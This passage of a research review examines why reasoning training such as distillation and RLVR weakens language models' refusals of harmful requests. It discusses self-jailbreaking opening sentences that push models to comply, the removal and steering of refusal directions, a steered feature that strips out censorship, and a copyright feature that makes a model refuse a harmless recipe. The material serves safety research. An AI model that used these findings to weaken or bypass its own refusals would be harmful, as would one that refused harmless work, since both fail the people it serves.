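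Training a model to imitate answers to harmless tasks can weaken its refusals, even when the training doesn't emphasize reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students trained to copy a teacher on harmless tasks became better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect appeared across model families and was larger when training used prompt templates. This suggests that imitation itself causes some of the damage that appears to come from reasoning training.

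A student may also copy links between how a chain of thought begins and how it ends. The main evidence is the set of opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues transferred from the Llama distill to the Qwen distill. For one request, the average scores after five different openings were as follows (0 is a refusal and 1 is a detailed harmful answer):

| Opening sentence | Llama distill (source) | Qwen distill |
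|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The openings have nearly the same order in both models, although the models come from different families. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both learned the links between openings and refusal from their common teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If so, the distilled models learned that traces with certain openings usually end in refusal, rather than a general rule for when to refuse. This could also explain why small differences in the first sentence have such large effects.

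A simpler explanation is that most models will continue with a task if the opening has already started on it. Yong and Bach found that self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1 also made models from other families comply, though those models had no known teacher in common with s1.1. Separating the explanations would require putting the same openings into a reasoning model with a different teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested transfer only from Llama to Qwen, and did not test the openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

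Even if the inheritance is real, it doesn't show that imitation damaged these models' refusals, because the refusals may have come from the teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student that imitates traces may learn the form of deliberation without all of its function. That would make its refusals fragile, but this is a different problem from losing refusals the model already had.

### Features that appear after distillation

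Researchers can look for what distillation adds inside a model by using a crosscoder. A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the activations of two models on the same text and describes both with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector in each model, and comparing the lengths of the two vectors shows which model uses the feature more:

share = length in distilled model / (length in distilled model + length in base model)

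A share of 0.5 means that the two models use the feature equally. If the vector has length 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model, the share is 0.75. A share near 1 means that the feature is practically unique to the distilled model.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on the Qwen distills with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and used activations from halfway through the network. The training text was 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's maths, science and code reasoning and 200 million tokens of general text.

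The base and distilled models shared most features about equally. The features unique to the distilled models included some for noticing a possible mistake and for checking an answer. When Baek and Tegmark switched off features linked to words such as "Wait", the distilled model became much less likely to produce those words, while the base model hardly changed. The average share was noticeably higher for the 14-billion-parameter model, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own.

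None of these features concerned refusal, but that is weak evidence that distillation left refusal unchanged. The crosscoder was trained mostly on technical reasoning and web pages. A feature that is active only when a model considers a harmful request would rarely appear in that text, so learning it would do little to improve the crosscoder's reconstruction. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compared the Llama distill with its base model in a similar way, but looked for features that affect the use of "wait", so it doesn't show whether distillation changed refusal either.

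Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, included chat conversations in their training text and did find features related to refusal. They changed the crosscoder's design so that some features belong to only one model, which stops it from favouring shared features. They then compared GPT-OSS-20B with the Qwen3-8B distill that DeepSeek released in May 2025.

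One feature unique to the distilled model tracked alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced answers that resembled propaganda, and steering the model in the opposite direction removed censorship. A feature unique to GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals of requests for copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

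The Qwen distill's political feature may have come from Qwen's pretraining, from the DeepSeek teacher's traces, or from both. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B when they compared it with a Llama model, and they make no claim about the origin of the distill's feature. GPT-OSS-20B is unrelated to the distill, so a difference between the two may have nothing to do with distillation.

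Comparing the distilled model with its parent would be more informative, but Jiralerspong and Bricken say their method can work poorly when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. They also report that most of the features it marks as unique to one model don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Crosscoder studies have shown that distilled models gain features for reasoning, but not yet that these models gain or lose features for refusing.

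### Copying refusals from a safer teacher

If supervised fine-tuning harmed refusal only because the traces contained no refusals, copying a teacher's refusals should fix the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained three smaller chat models to reproduce the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The students saw only the final replies, not the reasoning behind them.

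The team tested the students on a separate set of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages, where o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1%. All three students became less safe. The team then removed what it called boundary replies, which are safe but engage with a harmful subject at length, and repeated the training with only the simple refusals:

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After copying all replies | After copying simple refusals |
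|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases in Gemma and Qwen, but the increase in Llama could have been due to chance. Training all of Gemma's parameters, instead of the small add-on matrices used in the main experiment, gave nearly the same result (19.8%).

Another model classed a third of o1-mini's replies as boundary cases, including answers about controversial history and careful handling of unsafe role-play. These replies seem to explain much of the damage. A strong model can discuss a dangerous subject without giving dangerous help, but Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a weak student copying it may learn to discuss such subjects without learning the limits. They also hypothesize that the student amplifies the teacher's own weaknesses and that it forgets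 its earlier training.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Only 57% of the replies counted as simple refusals, so the second round of training also used a much smaller dataset. Gemma still got worse after training only on simple refusals, so the boundary replies can't explain that decline. All three students also lost maths ability in both rounds, and Llama fell from 70% to about 62% on GSM8k. Some forgetting seems likely even when a model trains only on safe text.

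Imitation can nevertheless improve refusal greatly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that supervised fine-tuning had made unsafe, on three sets of safety examples. Average safety scores reached 98.4% to 99.5%, but the model lost some reasoning ability. Refining the examples to fit the model better preserved safety and recovered reasoning ability.

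The choice of teacher also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on the safety reasoning of several teachers and found that the students' safety did not consistently increase with the teacher's size or capability. Copying a small teacher could also make a student less useful in general. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half its general usefulness when it copied a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill.

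Supervised fine-tuning can thus lower refusal, raise it or leave it roughly unchanged, depending on the training text. Yan and colleagues' comparison of shortcut and cleaned maths traces also supports this. The reasoning traces that developers usually copy do seem to be worse for refusal than RLVR, at least in the short runs that Cho and colleagues tested, but the imitation view is weak where it blames copying itself, which doesn't have a fixed effect.

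## Which measurements could decide between the views

Three of the four views describe the inside of a model after reasoning training. The fourth, that imitation causes the damage, is about which kind of training is responsible, so it could be true alongside any of the others. Deciding between the views requires comparing a model with its parent, and comparing models that learned the same maths in different ways.

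If the erosion view is right, the signal that produces refusals has shrunk or changed direction, and the change should grow as the model gets better at maths. It would be strong evidence against this view if a successor refused much less than its parent even though its refusal direction had kept the same length, orientation and effect.

If models instead recognise harm without acting on it, the harm signal at the end of the prompt should be as strong in the successor as in the parent, but the same push towards harm should produce fewer refusals in the successor. A clear drop in the harm signal would count against this view. So would a successor that needed no larger push than its parent to refuse, because its link from harm to refusal would then be working normally.

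If the decision to refuse has moved into the chain of thought, activations at the end of the prompt should predict refusal less accurately in the successor than in the parent, and switching thinking off should change how often the successor refuses. Ri and colleagues predicted refusal accurately from the first reasoning token, which is some evidence against such a move.

Comparing RLVR and distillation at equal gains in maths performance would test the imitation view. If RLVR reduced refusal as much as distillation did, the view would be wrong.

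### What each view predicts

| View | Length and rotation of the refusal direction | Harm probe at the end of the prompt | Projections during the reasoning | Causal effect of the direction | Refusal with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training erodes the safety structure | Shorter or rotated, more so as maths improves | Same or worse | Refusal low from the first token | Weaker than in the parent | Stays low |
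| Models recognise harm but don't act on it | Harm direction unchanged; refusal direction may shrink | Same as in the parent | Harm stays high while refusal is low | A push towards harm restores fewer refusals than in the parent | Stays low |
| The decision moves into the chain of thought | Short at the end of the prompt, longer in the reasoning | Same as in the parent | Refused and answered requests separate as the model writes | Direction from the reasoning matters more than the one from the prompt | Clearly different from thinking on |
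| Imitation does the damage | Large change after distillation, small after RLVR | Any drop comes after distillation | Close to the parent's after RLVR | Close to the parent's after RLVR | Low after distillation, close to the parent's after RLVR |

Some of these measurements separate the views poorly. All four views allow the harm probe to stay the same, so another finding like Tsatsos's, that a parent model's probe still works on its distilled version, would rule none of them out. Only a large drop in the probe's performance would help decide between them.

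Comparing the model with thinking on and off is more useful, provided that researchers also test the parent model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent refuses 95% of harmful requests and its successor refuses 40% when it thinks. If the successor refuses 90% with thinking off, most of the loss happens while it thinks. If it refuses 45% with thinking off, nearly all of the loss was there before it started thinking.

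*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The increases were statistically significant in all but the largest model. Most of the unsafe behaviour was present with thinking off, but these results can't show whether reasoning training caused it, because they don't include the parent models from before that training.

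A long chain of thought can also reach the token limit before the model answers, and a missing answer isn't a refusal. When Latif and colleagues kept only the requests that a model had answered in both modes, the gap at 4 billion parameters grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Models without a built-in switch for reasoning are harder to compare across modes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suppressed the chain of thought in OLMo 3's reasoning models by supplying an empty reasoning section, but a model that has rarely seen an empty section may behave oddly for that reason alone.

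### How far directions differ by chance

Two refusal directions computed from the same model will differ if they come from different prompts. To measure how much, Joad and colleagues computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful requests that a model had refused and 8,048 harmless ones it had answered, then recomputed the direction 100 times from random samples of 32 of each. The small-sample directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, an angle of about 16 degrees, and the lowest similarity was 0.90.

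Two small samples agree with each other less well than either agrees with the large pool. If their errors are independent, the cosines multiply, which gives 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. Joad and colleagues found the same figure when they compared separate estimates with one another. For a parent and its successor, the rule becomes

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(a × b)

where a is how well two independent estimates agree in the parent, and b is the same for the successor.

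The correction matters most where directions are unstable, as in the early and middle layers of Nguyen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B models, where agreement was only 0.7 to 0.8. If a is 0.92 and b is 0.75, the square root of their product is 0.83, so a researcher could measure a rotation of about 34 degrees when the direction had not rotated. That is as large as the rotations Tsatsos found after distillation.

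Tsatsos avoided most of this error by giving the parent and the successor the same prompts, so that any quirks of the sample affected both. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did the same, which allowed them to measure a cosine as high as 0.995. The result still depends on the choice of prompts. When Joad and colleagues built the reference from a different dataset, agreement dropped to 0.70.

A raw cosine can also mislead, because it mostly reflects a few entries in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. In the smallest of Tsatsos's four model families, the raw cosine between parent and successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. He therefore divided each entry by its standard deviation in the parent before comparing directions.

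### Directions borrowed from the parent

Projection onto the parent's direction can't tell a weakened signal from a rotated one, and the data from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give a rough idea of how much this matters. Multiplying the length of a successor's own direction by its cosine with the original gives the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original direction, which is what a borrowed direction would measure. The table applies this to their averages:

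| Model and training | Attack success rate | Change in length of its own direction | Change in gap along the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, plain | 69.6% | −28% | −47% |
| Mistral, exposure to refusals | 1.0% | −16% | −39% |
| Llama, plain | 38.3% | −12% | −22% |
| Llama, exposure to refusals | 1.2% | −9% | −25% |

The Llama model that trained on refusals is far safer than the one that didn't, but it looks more damaged when measured along the original refusal direction. Its own refusal direction is only 9% shorter than the original. Reporting both measurements would catch this mistake and take almost no extra work, since both come from the same activations.

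Removing a direction is also least informative in the models that matter most here, because successors that have largely stopped refusing have few refusals left to remove. After plain fine-tuning, the Mistral model refused only 15% of the 60 harmful requests in the removal test, or about nine. Removing its direction raised refusals by 29%, which is only two or three more.

Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations can test whether it still causes refusals, even if the model otherwise answers everything. But adding it strongly also makes a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers need to compare the strength required in the parent model and its successor, and count refusals of harmless requests at each strength.

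Even a clean removal test can reflect how a model learned to phrase its refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked its concentrated refusal signal to training examples that open with the same few words. He measured concentration with the stable rank, which is close to 1 when a set of vectors mostly lies along one line and rises as they spread out. For the opening words of the training refusals, it has a simple form:

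stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. More varied openings generally led to a more spread-out signal inside the model and made removing a single direction less effective. A distilled model learns from a teacher's traces, which probably open differently from a chat model's stock apologies. So if removing one direction has less effect on a distilled model than on its parent, the wording of the training data could be the cause, even if the decision to refuse has not moved into the chain of thought.

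### Separating harm from refusal

The difference-in-means direction reflects both harm and refusal in a parent model that refuses harmful requests. If its successor answers those requests, the direction reflects mostly harm, so the figures from before and after training measure different things.

Another two-number model shows how much this matters. The first number records harm, and the second records that the model is about to refuse. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0), harmful prompts that the model refuses are at (3, 4), and harmful prompts that it answers are at (3, 0). The parent refuses every harmful request, so its average harmful prompt is at (3, 4) and its direction has length 5. The successor refuses one in ten, so its average harmful prompt is at (3, 0.4).

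The direction's length has fallen from 5 to about 3, and its cosine with the parent's direction is 0.70, a rotation of about 45 degrees. But harmful requests still measure 3 on the harm axis, and the few refusals still measure 4 on the refusal axis. The apparent erosion therefore reflects only the lower refusal rate, and it would look the same whether the refusal mechanism was damaged or the chain of thought rarely triggered it.

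The remedy is to take the parent and the successor separately and subtract each model's activations on harmful requests it answers from its activations on harmful requests it refuses. This is difficult when the parent refuses nearly every harmful request, because few answered requests are left to compare. The refusal labels are also noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma checkpoint twice with the same settings, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in the first run but answered them in the second.

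Refusals of harmless requests offer another way to distinguish the two views, but the published results conflict. In Joad and colleagues' data, the direction computed from harmless requests that the model wrongly refused was nearly perpendicular to the standard refusal direction (cosine about 0.10). *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 between the direction for unsafe requests and the direction for questions the model can't answer, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number.

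The method probably explains a good part of the difference. For the second result, the researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts that shared a topic and format, so that each refused prompt had a nearly identical one that the models answered. This cancels much of the effect of subject matter, which dominates an ordinary comparison. They also reported the layer where the two directions agreed most, which raises the reported agreement. If the standard direction contains a general tendency to refuse, matched prompts would be a good way to track it through reasoning training. Yin and colleagues' probe, which was trained on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, could also benefit from matched prompts.

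### Templates and token positions

A reasoning model often starts its chain of thought where a chat model would start its answer, so a weaker refusal signal at the end of the prompt might mean only that the reasoning model isn't about to answer yet.

Tsatsos gave every model raw text with no chat template and averaged over the last eight tokens. Parent and successor therefore received identical input, but the instruction-tuned models ran outside their normal format. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could read the same template token in each model because their fine-tuning didn't change the template.

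Running both models in both templates would separate the effect of the template from the effect of the weights. If the parent's refusal signal also drops in the successor's template, part of the drop comes from the template. Any difference that remains when both models get the same text comes from the weights.

### One parent and two kinds of training

To settle most of this disagreement, researchers could start with one parent model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and hasn't yet learned to reason at length. They would train one copy by RLVR on a set of maths questions and another by distillation on a stronger model's solutions to the same questions. They would save checkpoints of both copies often and compare those with equal maths scores, even if they aren't the final ones. Cho and colleagues' cleanest comparison didn't match maths scores, and their distilled models had improved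 at maths far more than their RLVR model.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would take every measurement in the table of predictions, with thinking on and off, using both the parent model's directions and newly computed ones. They would also count refusals of harmless requests. Frequent checkpoints would show the order of events. If the refusal direction shrinks well before refusals drop, the shrinkage could be a cause. If the two fall together, the shrinkage may only reflect the change in behaviour, as in the example with harm and refusal on separate axes.

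*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes much of the training this design needs. It compares reinforcement learning with distillation on the same dataset, using Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved reasoning less, even when the teacher had eight attempts at each question and the student saw only correct solutions. A study that matches these models on reasoning ability might therefore have to compare an early reinforcement learning checkpoint with a late distilled one.

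One variant in that work would be especially useful for testing the imitation view, because its teacher was made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own parent model. Adding this variant as a third run would help separate the effect of copying itself from the effect of what the teacher writes. If the student lost refusal but its teacher hadn't, copying would be the more likely cause. If only students of a different teacher lost refusal, that would point to the text.

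The tests would need to be large. Cho and colleagues found that RLVR raised harmful answers by about 2 percentage points in models with instruction-tuned parents. To detect a 2-point difference between two models that each give harmful answers about 10% of the time, at two standard errors, researchers need around 1,800 requests per model. The 313 that Yong and Bach used would give a standard error of about 2.4 points, larger than the effect. (Giving both models the same requests should reduce these numbers somewhat.)

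Repeated runs with different task orders also matter. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model, the attack success rate after training on science questions was 10.4% when science was the first task, but averaged 47.7% when it was the last. A single run could therefore be very misleading, depending on when the maths data came.

### The nearest existing studies

No study described here has run the whole design, but several have run parts of it. Tsatsos's comparison comes closest to the internal measurements, although it included no safety-trained parents and did not test refusal. He left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed. Their activations on each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the parent's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The small change fits the imitation view, but it may also mean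 that those models had learned very little.

The best public material for a proper test is OLMo 3. Its developers, in *Olmo 3* (2025), describe a reasoning model called Think, which went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then RLVR. They also released RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RLVR on maths, code, instruction following or a general mix. Latif and colleagues measured how often twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe final answers on two sets of harmful requests:

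| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |

The reasoning model is less safe than the instruction-tuned one at each stage, but the two aren't independent. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Instruct model started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and then trained on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed. So the drop from 8.9% to 3.0% came after this further training, and neither model is a chat model that later learned to reason.

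The Think model's last training stage is the closest case to RLVR on a model that already refuses. Preference training had raised the model's unsafe rate, and RLVR then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This slightly supports the imitation view. But the model could already reason before RLVR, so this stage can't show what happens when a chat model first learns to reason.

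The RL-Zero models show that RLVR can greatly change behaviour on harmful requests, at least when it starts from a base model. Their rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on the general mix, compared with 39.0% for the parent model. Training on maths moved the rate by only 4 points, so an experiment that trained only on maths might understate the effect of RLVR in practice.

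Two studies have followed internal signals through similar releases. Labunets computed the refusal direction at each training stage of OLMo 2. The direction changed little from supervised fine-tuning through RLVR, although removing it had a smaller effect at the supervised stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used checkpoints saved during RL-Zero training on code. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy at recalling obligations from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a newly trained probe showed no trend. The model seemed to keep the information but use it less well, as the recognition view predicts for harm. However, a flat trend on one model is weak evidence that no information was lost.

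A team could run the matched experiment now, without waiting for a new release, because the OLMo developers have published the RL-Zero training data and their reinforcement learning code. The team would teach the base model to refuse without any reasoning, check that it does, and then train some copies of it by RLVR and others by distillation.
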